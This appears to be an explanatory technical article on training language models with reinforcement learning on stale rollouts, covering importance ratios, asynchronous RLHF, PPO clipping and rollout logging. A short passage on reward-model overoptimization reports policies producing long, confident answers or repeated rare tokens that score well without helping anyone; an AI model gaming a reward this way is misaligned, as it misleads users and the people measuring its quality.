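# Training language models on rollouts from earlier policies: importance ratios, staleness and asynchronous RLHF

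## How a language model is trained on its own samples

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict ordinary text and imitate example answers. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, a program or a second model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights (its billions of internal numbers) to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The adjusted model then responds to the next batch of prompts.

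Alternating between generating and learning wastes hardware, so many training systems now do both at the same time. The model then learns from text written by a slightly older version of itself, although the method's mathematics assumes text from the current version.

### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. Reinforcement learning calls any rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions a *policy*, and a language model is one, with tokens as its actions. The usual symbol is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

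$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The product of thousands of token probabilities can become too small for a computer to represent, so implementations store the logarithms of the probabilities and add them. If a policy gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09 and log-probability −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41.

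A *rollout* is one response sampled from the policy for training. For a model that acts as an agent, running commands or searching the web, a rollout is the whole episode, including the tools' outputs.

The *reward* is a number that measures how good the rollout was. Where a task has a checkable answer, a short program can supply it. In one experiment on school mathematics problems, *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matched the correct one and 0 otherwise. No such program exists for judging summaries or the helpfulness of replies, so developers train a *reward model*, a network that learns from pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer and then scores new responses. Either way, the model usually receives one reward for the complete response. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,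 points out that the standard problem is simpler than classical reinforcement learning because prompts come from a dataset, the response does not determine the next prompt, and one can treat the whole response as a single action.

### The REINFORCE gradient

The aim is to raise the average reward of the policy's own responses, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]$. An optimiser needs the gradient of this quantity, the direction in which to move the weights. The reward itself may have no gradient, since a pass-or-fail checker is not a smooth function of anything. But the weights affect the average only through the probabilities of the responses, and for any probability $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting this in gives

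$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over samples, so a program can estimate it by sampling some responses, scoring them, and averaging the results. This is the REINFORCE estimator, and nearly all later methods in the field are variations on it. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in weight space that most quickly makes response $y$ more probable. REINFORCE moves the weights along that direction by an amount proportional to the reward.

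In this bare form the estimate is very noisy. If all rewards happen to lie between 7 and 8, every sampled response gets a strong push upwards, and the useful information sits in the small differences between pushes. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b(x)$, some estimate of the reward one would expect on that prompt:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(R(x,y) - b(x))\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

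The difference $R - b$ is the *advantage*. The update raises the probability of a response that did better than expected and lowers the probability of one that did worse. Subtracting $b$ doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1 and so $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$.

Both derivations require $y \sim \pi_\theta$, meaning that the responses must come from the policy whose gradient we are computing. If they come from an older policy, the average is no longer the gradient of $J$, and the baseline term no longer averages to exactly zero. The importance ratio corrects both problems.

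### Human feedback and its imperfect reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this method with rewards from a reward model. For InstructGPT, whose recipe Lambert treats as the foundation of later ones, OpenAI first trained the model to imitate roughly 10,000 example answers. It then trained a reward model on human comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts, and finally ran reinforcement learning against that reward model on 31,000 prompts.

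The last stage does not maximise the reward alone. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single sampled response, it is estimated as the log-probability under the policy in training minus the log-probability under the starting model. This estimate is large when training has made a response likely that was very unlikely under the starting model. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes the divergence. In most RLHF runs, the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays frozen and serves as the reference for this penalty, unlike the recent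 policy versions that generate stale rollouts.

The penalty is meant to limit *overoptimization*. A reward model only approximates what people want, and strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs where the approximation is wrong. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and rare tokens repeated because the reward model happens to score them highly.

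Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label training data for a proxy reward model. They then optimised policies against the proxy and tracked the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises their result as a gold score that rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and then declines. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty, a popular safeguard, raised the proxy score attainable at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. KL penalties have become less common as training shifts towards checkable answers, and Lambert notes that many such setups switch them off.

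### Four algorithm families

The algorithms in common use differ mainly in where the baseline comes from.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network, the value function, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come, and uses the prediction as the baseline. It also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) drops the extra network and samples several responses to the same prompt. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the others. If one of four answers to a mathematics problem is right, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the right answer gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer gets −1/3.

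Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the mean reward of the whole group from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns the same four rewards into advantages of about 1.73 and −0.58. If all four answers get the same reward, all advantages are zero, and the group contributes nothing even though it took as much compute to generate as any other.

Online DPO takes its loss from direct preference optimization, a method for learning from pairs of responses. The policy generates two responses, the reward model picks the better one, and the update widens the gap between their log-probabilities, each measured relative to the starting model.

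### One training step, in turns and in parallel

Each training step involves generating responses and training on them. Generation produces tokens one at a time, while training processes complete responses in bulk, so engineers have built separate software for each. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that vLLM, a dedicated generation library, produced text from a 7-billion-parameter model about 12 times as fast as a popular training library.

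The largest experiment in "Asynchronous RLHF" trains a chatbot based on Meta's 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 on eight graphics processors (GPUs). One GPU generates responses with vLLM, and the other seven train the model. In the synchronous version, the seven training GPUs sit idle for 21 seconds while the generation GPU produces a batch of responses. They then train for 33 seconds while the generation GPU sits idle, because it needs the new weights before it can start the next batch. Each step takes 54 seconds, and 180 of its 432 GPU-seconds (42%) are idle.

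The asynchronous version removes the waiting by training on responses generated during the previous step. While the seven GPUs train on that batch, the generation GPU generates the next one. At the end of the step, the generation GPU receives the new weights and the training GPUs receive the new responses. Each update therefore uses responses generated with the weights from one update earlier, which is the smallest amount of *staleness* such a system can have.

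| Chatbot run of Noukhovitch and colleagues | Generation GPU | Seven training GPUs | Length of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | works 21 s, idles 33 s | idle 21 s, work 33 s | 54 s |
| Asynchronous, in the ideal case | works 21 s, idles 12 s | work 33 s | 33 s |
| Asynchronous, as measured | works 26 s, idles 13 s | work 39 s | 39 s |

The measured step takes longer than the ideal, and they think there are two reasons. Python, the language of the training code, runs only one thread at a time, so the two halves sometimes block each other. Sending the updated weights to the generation GPU also takes time.

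With a fixed division of GPUs, overlapping generation and training can at best shorten a step from the sum of the two times to the longer of the two. The maximum speedup is therefore a factor of two, when the times are equal. They were nearly equal in the school mathematics run, where generation took 12.2 seconds, answer checking 0.1 and training 12.8. Overlapping them cut the step from 25.5 seconds to 15.1, compared with an ideal of 12.9.

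In the chatbot run, training took longer than generating rollouts. Models that write long chains of reasoning tend to reverse this, though the share of time spent on generation depends a lot on the workload. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that generating rollouts took between 63% and 87% of each iteration on three production workloads, with the highest figure for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) includes its own measurements, which are lower, at 49% on ordinary production-style responses and 58% on a variant with longer reasoning.

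Much of the waste comes from a few very long responses, because a synchronous batch cannot finish until its slowest response does. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *DORA* that the longest 1% of responses are more than ten times the median length. In one of Qin and colleagues' workloads, the longest responses accounted for nearly half of the generation time.

Newer asynchronous systems therefore do more than overlap two neighbouring batches. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a system in which the generation GPUs stop only to load new weights. Finished groups of responses go into a buffer, and the trainer takes whatever is ready, so a slow response doesn't hold up generation or training, but it may be several updates old when it arrives.

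Instead of being split between generation and learning, all the GPUs can alternate between the two. Yang, Li and Wen (2026) timed such a system on four GPUs in *CTRL* and found that generation took 56% of the step, learning 39%, and switching weights in and out 5%. All the GPUs are used in both phases, but the phases run one after another, so their times add up. Splitting the GPUs and running the two jobs asynchronously doesn't guarantee full use either. With two GPUs on each job, they measured 83% activity, because generation has to pause when it gets too far ahead of the trainer.

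Asynchronous training is now used in production. Hu and colleagues at Meituan, a Chinese company, used it on thousands of accelerators to train a model of about 500 billion parameters. But many practitioners still prefer synchronous training for its convergence and stable rewards, according to Qin and colleagues, who built a faster synchronous system for that reason. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes most large-scale implementations as synchronous, though the only work it cites for this dates from 2022.

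### On-policy, online and offline

*Online* training is easily confused with *on-policy* training. Training is online if new responses keep arriving while it runs, and it is on-policy if those responses come from the exact policy that the next update will change.

REINFORCE as derived above is online and on-policy. Ordinary DPO is *offline* because it learns from a fixed collection of response pairs, which people or other models may have written. If the policy starts making a new kind of mistake during training, no example of that mistake receives a low score. Asynchronous training is online but off-policy. Its responses come from slightly earlier versions of the model being trained, so new mistakes are scored a few updates late.

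Synchronous training can also be off-policy. According to Lambert, it is common to take one to four gradient steps on each batch of rollouts. The first step is on-policy, but it changes the weights, so any later steps train on rollouts from an earlier policy.

There is decent evidence that learning from the model's own output matters. Lambert reports that several comparisons put DPO and its variants slightly behind online reinforcement learning, and that developers still use them because they are much simpler to run. He also describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues on why a model forgets less of its earlier abilities under reinforcement learning than when it imitates fixed examples. On-policy data accounted for the whole difference, and making bad responses less likely, which reinforcement learning also does, had no discernible effect. An asynchronous run with recent rollouts may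 keep most of these benefits, but from its first stale batch onwards the plain REINFORCE average is no longer the gradient of the current policy's reward.

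## What the importance ratio corrects

Suppose a developer wants the average of some quantity $f(y)$ over responses from the current policy $\pi$, but has only responses that an older version of the model wrote. The distribution those responses really came from is the *behaviour policy*, $\mu$. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu$ turns an average over one distribution into an average over the other (the prompt $x$ is left out to keep the formula short):

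$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)\, f(y) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\, f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\, f(y)\right]$$

The factor $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ is the *importance ratio*. It weights each response by its probability under the current policy relative to the old one, so a response that is twice as likely under the current policy counts double.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0. The old policy gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and the current policy gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. The current policy's average reward is therefore 0.8. In a large sample from the old policy, half the answers are A, so the plain average is 0.5, which is the old policy's reward. The importance ratios are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for B. Weighting the rewards by these ratios gives an average of 0.5 × 1.6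 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0 = 0.8, which matches the current policy's average reward and requires no new answers.

The identity requires $\mu$ to give positive probability to everything that $\pi$ can produce. If the old policy never answered A, the sample would contain only Bs and the weighted average would be 0, because weighting can't add a response that is missing from the data. Language models meet this condition in principle because they give every token positive probability, but truncated sampling breaks it. Even when the condition holds, the estimate can still be unreliable if the old policy rarely produces a response. If it gave A a probability of 0.001, a batch of 500 answers would contain no A about 61% of the time, and any A that did appear would have a weight of 800.

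Statisticians have used importance sampling since the 1940s. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, brought it to reinforcement learning. They used episodes from one policy to estimate how well another would do, and analysed several estimators for problems small enough to store in a table. Csáji (2006), in *Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, gives the formula for one of them, which multiplies each reward by the ratios of the actions leading up to it and ignores later actions. Leaving out later actions rarely helps with language models, because their reward usually arrives after the last token and the product then has to cover the whole response.

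### The off-policy policy gradient

Training needs the gradient of the average reward as well as its value. By the identity, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)} R(y)\right]$. The old policy stays fixed while the weights $\theta$ change, so only the numerator has a gradient, and $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ as before. This gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\,\big(R(y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

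which is REINFORCE with one extra factor. Subtracting the baseline $b$ is harmless again, because the ratio turns the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over old samples back into an average over the current policy, and that average is zero.

In the two-answer example, let a single weight $\theta$ control the choice, with $\pi(A) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\pi(A) = 0.8$, increasing $\theta$ raises $\log\pi(A)$ at a rate of 0.2 and lowers $\log\pi(B)$ at a rate of 0.8. The true gradient of the average reward is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Estimates from a large sample of the old policy's answers come out as follows:

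| Gradient estimated from old answers | No baseline | Baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the ratio | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| With the ratio | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Without the importance ratio, the choice of baseline changes the result of training. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. On old data, a positive baseline pushes the policy away from the distribution that produced the data, and a negative baseline pulls the policy back toward it.

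They also work out what uncorrected REINFORCE maximises when good responses earn 1 and bad ones −1:

$$\sum_{y\ \text{good}} \mu(y)\log\pi(y) \;-\; \sum_{y\ \text{bad}} \mu(y)\log\pi(y)$$

The second sum grows without limit as the probability of a single bad response approaches zero. On-policy training avoids this because a very unlikely response rarely appears in the batch. An old batch contains the response as often as before, so without the ratio, every pass lowers its probability again at full strength. The importance ratio removes most of this effect. Once the current policy gives B a probability of 0.01, B's weight is only 0.02. When Le Roux and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on school mathematics without the ratio, its accuracy fell substantially as the data became more off-policy.

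### Whole responses and single tokens

The ratio for a whole response, or *sequence ratio*, is the product of its tokens' ratios. Software computes it by adding up the tokens' log-probabilities under each policy, subtracting the old policy's total from the current policy's, and exponentiating the result. Small differences compound over a long response. If the current policy gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old policy did, the sequence ratio is about 21,000.

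Most implementations therefore use the *token ratio*, multiplying the gradient of each token by the ratio of that token alone:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\big(R(y)-b\big)\sum_t \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid y_{<t})}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\right]$$

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* that weighting each token by only its own ratio gives a biased approximation of the gradient. The exact weight for the token at position $t$ is the sequence ratio, which also includes the ratios before and after $t$. The earlier ratios adjust for how often the current policy would reach this prefix (the prompt and the tokens so far). The later ones adjust for how the current policy would continue, and so for the reward this token would lead to.

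Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a ratio comparing token probabilities from the inference and training software corrects the choice of the next token given the observed prefix, but does not reweight the prefixes themselves. The same is true when the two probabilities come from older and newer weights.

For example, suppose the first token of a response commits the model to doing algebra or to guessing, and the second token is the final answer. The old policy chose each opening half the time, while the current policy chooses algebra with probability 0.8. Once the opening is fixed, both policies give the same probabilities to the final answer, so the second token's ratio is always 1. But half of the old responses open with a guess, compared with a fifth of the current policy's. Sequence ratios correct for this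 by weighting the second token's gradient by 1.6 after algebra and by 0.4 after a guess. Token ratios weight both by 1, so the second token's gradient after a guess gets 2.5 times the weight it should.

In this example, the first token's gradient is correct only because the two policies finish their responses in the same way. If the current policy had also become better at algebra, the rewards in the old data would understate the value of choosing algebra.

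### PPO's clipped objective

The bias of token ratios shrinks as the two policies get closer, and according to Yao and colleagues, classical theory still guarantees improvement when they are close enough. Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove a guarantee of this kind for GRPO with whole-response ratios and rewards between 0 and 1. If an update changes the current policy $\pi_k$ into $\pi$, then on each prompt

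$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_k) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}A_\mu(y)\right] - 2\,\frac{1-\sigma_\mu}{\sigma_\mu}\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\mu) - 2\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi_k,\mu)$$

Here $A_\mu$ is the advantage calculated from the old policy's mean reward and standard deviation $\sigma_\mu$ (the proof adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero). TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The last term depends only on staleness, so a TV distance of 0.1 between the current and old policies lowers the guaranteed improvement by 0.2 regardless of the update. The middle term grows very large on prompts that the old policy almost always or almost never solved.

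The bound is too loose for a developer to use it to determine how much staleness is safe. In the two-answer example, an update on fresh data that changes the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2 raises the average reward by 0.3, but the guaranteed improvement is 0.6 − 0.6 − 0 = 0. The bound does support the general advice to keep $\pi$, $\pi_k$ and $\mu$ close to one another.

PPO does this with a simple rule. Write $\rho$ for the importance ratio, $\hat A$ for the estimated advantage and $\epsilon$ for a small number such as 0.2. PPO maximises

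$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\;\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)\right]$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the band from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest edge of the band. A replaced ratio is a constant, and a constant has no gradient. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two terms, this happens only when the policy has already moved past the band in the direction the advantage favours:

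| With $\epsilon$ = 0.2 | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | gradient, weighted by the ratio | gradient, weighted by the ratio | no gradient |
| Negative advantage | no gradient | gradient, weighted by the ratio | gradient, weighted by the ratio |

With a baseline of 0.5 in the two-answer example, A has a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.6, while B has a negative advantage and a ratio of 0.4. Both fall in cells without a gradient, so PPO gets no further gradient from this batch, although the true gradient is 0.16. The rule keeps one batch from moving the policy far, and little learning is lost when fresh batches arrive often. Le Roux and colleagues object that it limits learning once a run takes more than a handful of updates on the same data. In the bottom right cell, the ratio has no upper limit, so a bad response that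 has become much more likely can still cause a very large update.

PPO usually uses one old policy for two purposes. Its probabilities form the denominator of the ratio, and it is also the *proximal policy*, the recent version of the model that the update should stay close to. When rollouts arrive several updates late, one policy no longer suits both purposes, because a ratio may lie outside the clipping band before the first update on that batch. Mroueh and colleagues derive an objective that centres the band on $\pi_k/\mu$, the ratio before the update, so a response whose ratio starts at 1.6 would have a band from 1.4 to 1.8. In their experiments they set the centre to 1 instead, a reasonable approximation for a short lag, and found training more stable.

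For language models, PPO and GRPO usually compute a separate importance ratio for each token. This ratio corrects for the difference in the probability that the current and earlier policies give that token, but not for the earlier policy having generated the tokens before it. Both methods use clipping to limit how far the two policies drift apart during the updates on a batch.

### The dispute over Contrastive Policy Gradient

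Some researchers argue that the right loss needs no importance ratio. Flet-Berliac and colleagues proposed Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG) in 2024 to learn from responses from any source, and presented RLOO as a special case of it. Noukhovitch and colleagues wanted a version of RLOO that would tolerate stale rollouts, and disagreed that CoPG was one.

Their objection is a matter of algebra. They write the CoPG loss for one of two sampled responses as the first expression below, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the response and $\hat A$ is its reward minus the other response's reward. The second expression is their alternative before clipping. (Both are quantities to maximise.)

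$$L_{\text{CoPG}} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\,\hat A \qquad\qquad L_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\,\hat A$$

The logarithm of a quotient is a difference, $\log\pi_\theta - \log\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the second part doesn't depend on $\theta$. It vanishes from the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{CoPG}} = \hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y) \qquad\qquad \nabla_\theta L_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\,\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

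The left-hand gradient is plain RLOO. Dividing by the old probability inside the logarithm changes the value of the loss but not the weight updates, so it corrects nothing. When the ratio is outside the logarithm, the old probability remains in the gradient. Noukhovitch and colleagues add PPO's clipping to this second loss and call the result Proximal RLOO.

The comparison between Proximal RLOO and the CoPG-style loss used a 410-million-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts. In each round the model generated $N$ mini-batches and then took one update on each, so at $N = 16$ the last update used summaries from 15 updates earlier. At that setting, performance with the CoPG-style loss fell to 0, while Proximal RLOO remained robust. Before any reinforcement learning, the model had beaten the human-written summaries about 25% of the time, so a score of 0 means that training removed an ability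 it already had.

CoPG had neither the ratio nor clipping, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to Proximal RLOO's success. Yao and colleagues conclude from their own analysis and experiments that clipping matters much more than importance sampling in GRPO. Separating the two effects in Proximal RLOO would require one run with only the ratio and another with only clipping.

The case for CoPG rests on a different idea of what the loss should achieve. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes the method as a policy gradient that works on off-policy data without importance sampling, and that can find the best policy under the standard KL-penalised objective even from a fixed dataset. For that objective, with penalty coefficient $\beta$ and starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy has a distinctive property. The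 quantity

$$a(y) = R(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

is the same for every response to a given prompt. A loss can therefore take pairs of responses and penalise the squared difference between their values of $a$. Yao and colleagues cite CoPG as an earlier use of such a loss. Its gradient has the same form as RLOO's, with $a$ in place of the reward, and contains no importance ratio.

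Suppose the starting model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and $\beta$ is 0.72. The best policy then gives A about 0.8 and B about 0.2, and $a$ is about 0.66 for both answers, so every pair has a gradient of zero whether the dataset is 90% A or 10% A. With enough data covering all the possible responses, training ends at the same policy wherever the data came from, though the source affects how it gets there. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) trains on old rollouts with a closely related squared loss, which also requires a sampling distribution that can produce every response.

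This argument depends on the penalty inside $a$, which grows as the policy moves and eventually cancels the difference in reward. In the loss that Noukhovitch and colleagues write, $\hat A$ contains only rewards, so a pair containing A and B always has a reward difference of 1 and keeps pushing in the same direction however far the policy has moved. Their runs did use a KL penalty, but their equations leave it out, so it is unclear whether the version they tested recalculated the penalty at every update, as the argument requires. Their algebra is correct for the loss they wrote, but it doesn't refute the argument for a loss with the penalty inside $a$.

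Yao and colleagues extend the ratio-free argument by using the current policy as the reference in the squared loss and taking a single gradient step. Because $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are equal at that point, the logarithm of their ratio is zero, and the step is exactly REINFORCE with the group's mean reward as its baseline. The derivation assumes nothing about which policy generated the responses. But the reference changes with every step, so the target policy is no longer fixed, and they warn that the method can converge to an inferior policy.

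They show this with three possible actions. Suppose, for illustration, that the old policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and that their rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0. The old policy's average reward is 0.58. If each answer has its own adjustable score, uncorrected REINFORCE on this data changes that score in proportion to the answer's old probability times its reward above average:

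- A: 0.1 × (1 − 0.58) = 0.042
- B: 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.58) = 0.132
- C: 0.3 × (0 − 0.58) = −0.174

B's score rises three times as fast as A's at every step, and the policy ends up choosing B although A is better. The importance ratio replaces the old probabilities and average with current ones. Once the policy mostly chooses B, the current average reward is close to 0.8, and only A's reward remains clearly above it. Asynchronous training also replaces the old data every few updates, which limits how far training without the ratio can go wrong.

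According to *Command A*, Cohere mostly ran CoPG offline or online on-policy, so its use of the method isn't conclusive evidence about asynchronous training. In the on-policy case, CoPG is equivalent to RLOO, and there is no older policy to correct for.

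## What must be recorded with each rollout

An importance ratio divides a token's probability under the current policy by the probability with which the sampler drew it. The trainer can compute the numerator at any time because it holds the current policy. The denominator is harder to recover later, because the sampler may have drawn the token several updates ago and may have loaded new weights since. If the system didn't save that probability, or saved a similar but different number, the ratio is wrong regardless of how stale the rollout is.

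The text of the response isn't enough to reconstruct it. A complete record of a rollout contains the following:

| Saved with the rollout | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Token identities of the prompt and response | The trainer may score tokens that the model never sampled |
| Log-probability of each sampled token, under the distribution the sampler really used | The ratio has no exact denominator |
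| Temperature and other sampling settings | The trainer can't apply the same settings to the current policy |
| The set of tokens that top-k or top-p allowed at each position | The trainer can't restrict the current policy to the same choices |
| Model version | Nobody can measure the staleness or find the matching checkpoint |

### Token identities

A tokenizer converts text into tokens and back. It always splits a given string the same way, but a model samples tokens one at a time and can produce the same string from a different sequence of tokens. In an example from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), a model generates "Hel" and then "lo", but the tokenizer converts the saved text, "Hello", into a single token.

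Suppose the model gives the token "Hel" a probability of 0.02, "lo" after it 0.9, and the single token "Hello" 0.5. If the sampler produces "Hel" and then "lo", the word has probability 0.018, but a trainer that retokenizes the text as "Hello" computes 0.5. The ratio is about 28, although the weights haven't changed. Later tokens are also affected, because the trainer computes their probabilities after a different token prefix from the one the model had when sampling. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* points out that token ratios can't correct this error because the two sequences no longer match token for token.

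Agents run into this more often because they call the model many times in one episode, and most agent frameworks exchange text with it, not tokens. When the model writes a tool call, software parses it into a structured object and later converts the object back into text for the next prompt. The new text may add a space after every comma, which changes the tokens. According to vLLM, some parsers also repair invalid tool calls, so the model's mistake disappears from the training data and training can't correct it.

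Chat templates, which turn a list of messages into one prompt, can also delete tokens. The default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 remove any model reasoning that came before the latest user message. Some agent software sends terminal output as a user message, so after each command the template deletes the reasoning that led to it.

These changes do the most damage when a trainer joins all the calls of an episode into one sequence. A typical software-engineering task takes 30 to 50 calls, and according to LMSYS, training on one joined sequence takes about a tenth of the compute needed for separate samples. But the joined sequence is correct only if each prompt begins with the exact tokens of the previous prompt and response. The Miles training system therefore keeps one growing list of tokens per episode, converts only the new messages into tokens, and appends them. Microsoft's Agent Lightning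 avoids joining by treating each call as its own sample.

The record must also mark which tokens the model sampled. Tool outputs have no behaviour probability, so the trainer must leave them out of the loss. It must also leave out tokens that software edits after sampling. For example, GLM-4.7 ends its turn by sampling the marker that opens the next message, but the next message is sometimes of a different type. Miles then replaces the marker with the correct one and gives that position zero weight in the loss.

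### The distribution the sampler used

Sampling settings change the model's probabilities before the software draws a token. A temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$\mu(v) = \frac{\pi(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_w \pi(w)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward tokens that are already likely. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

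Suppose a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that no update has happened since sampling. The true ratio is then the model's own probability divided by the sampler's:

| Model's probability | Sampler at temperature 0.5 | True ratio | Sampler with top-p of 0.8 | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.783 | 0.77 | 0.667 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.196 | 1.53 | 0.333 | 0.9 |
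| 0.1 | 0.022 | 4.6 | 0 | none |

At temperature 0.5, the third token appears in about 2% of draws instead of 10%, and its weight of 4.6 exactly offsets this on average. This works because every token can still appear.

It works poorly with PPO's clipping, though, because all three ratios lie outside the usual band from 0.8 to 1.2 before the first update. The second and third tokens get no gradient when the advantage is positive, and the first gets none when it is negative. Dividing the current policy's logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) by the same temperature avoids this. The ratios then start at 1, and training improves the policy at temperature 0.5 instead of at temperature 1.

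With top-p, both surviving tokens have a ratio of 0.9, and the third token is never sampled. If the third token were the right answer, reweighting would not reveal that. For this reason, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) turned off top-p in their asynchronous experiments in *Stale but Stable*.

Now suppose the system saved the model's own probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, from before truncation. The current policy still gives 0.6 and 0.3, so every ratio is 1. The same happens at temperature 0.5. This error is easy to miss because developers expect a ratio of 1 on fresh, on-policy data.

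### What vLLM returns by default

vLLM returns this misleading number unless the developer changes a setting. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* lists the default as "raw" log-probabilities, which vLLM computes before any adjustment. The "processed" option returns them after temperature, top-k and top-p. In the order of steps that vLLM documents for its sampler, the raw log-probabilities come first, followed by penalties for repetition, then temperature, and finally top-k and top-p.

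The order in which the sampler applies temperature and top-p affects which tokens survive. With a top-p of 0.75 at temperature 1, two tokens in the example survive, because the first token's probability of 0.6 falls short of 0.75. At temperature 0.5, the first token's probability rises to 0.783, so only that token survives. A trainer that reconstructs the sampler's distribution has to apply the steps in the same order as the sampler.

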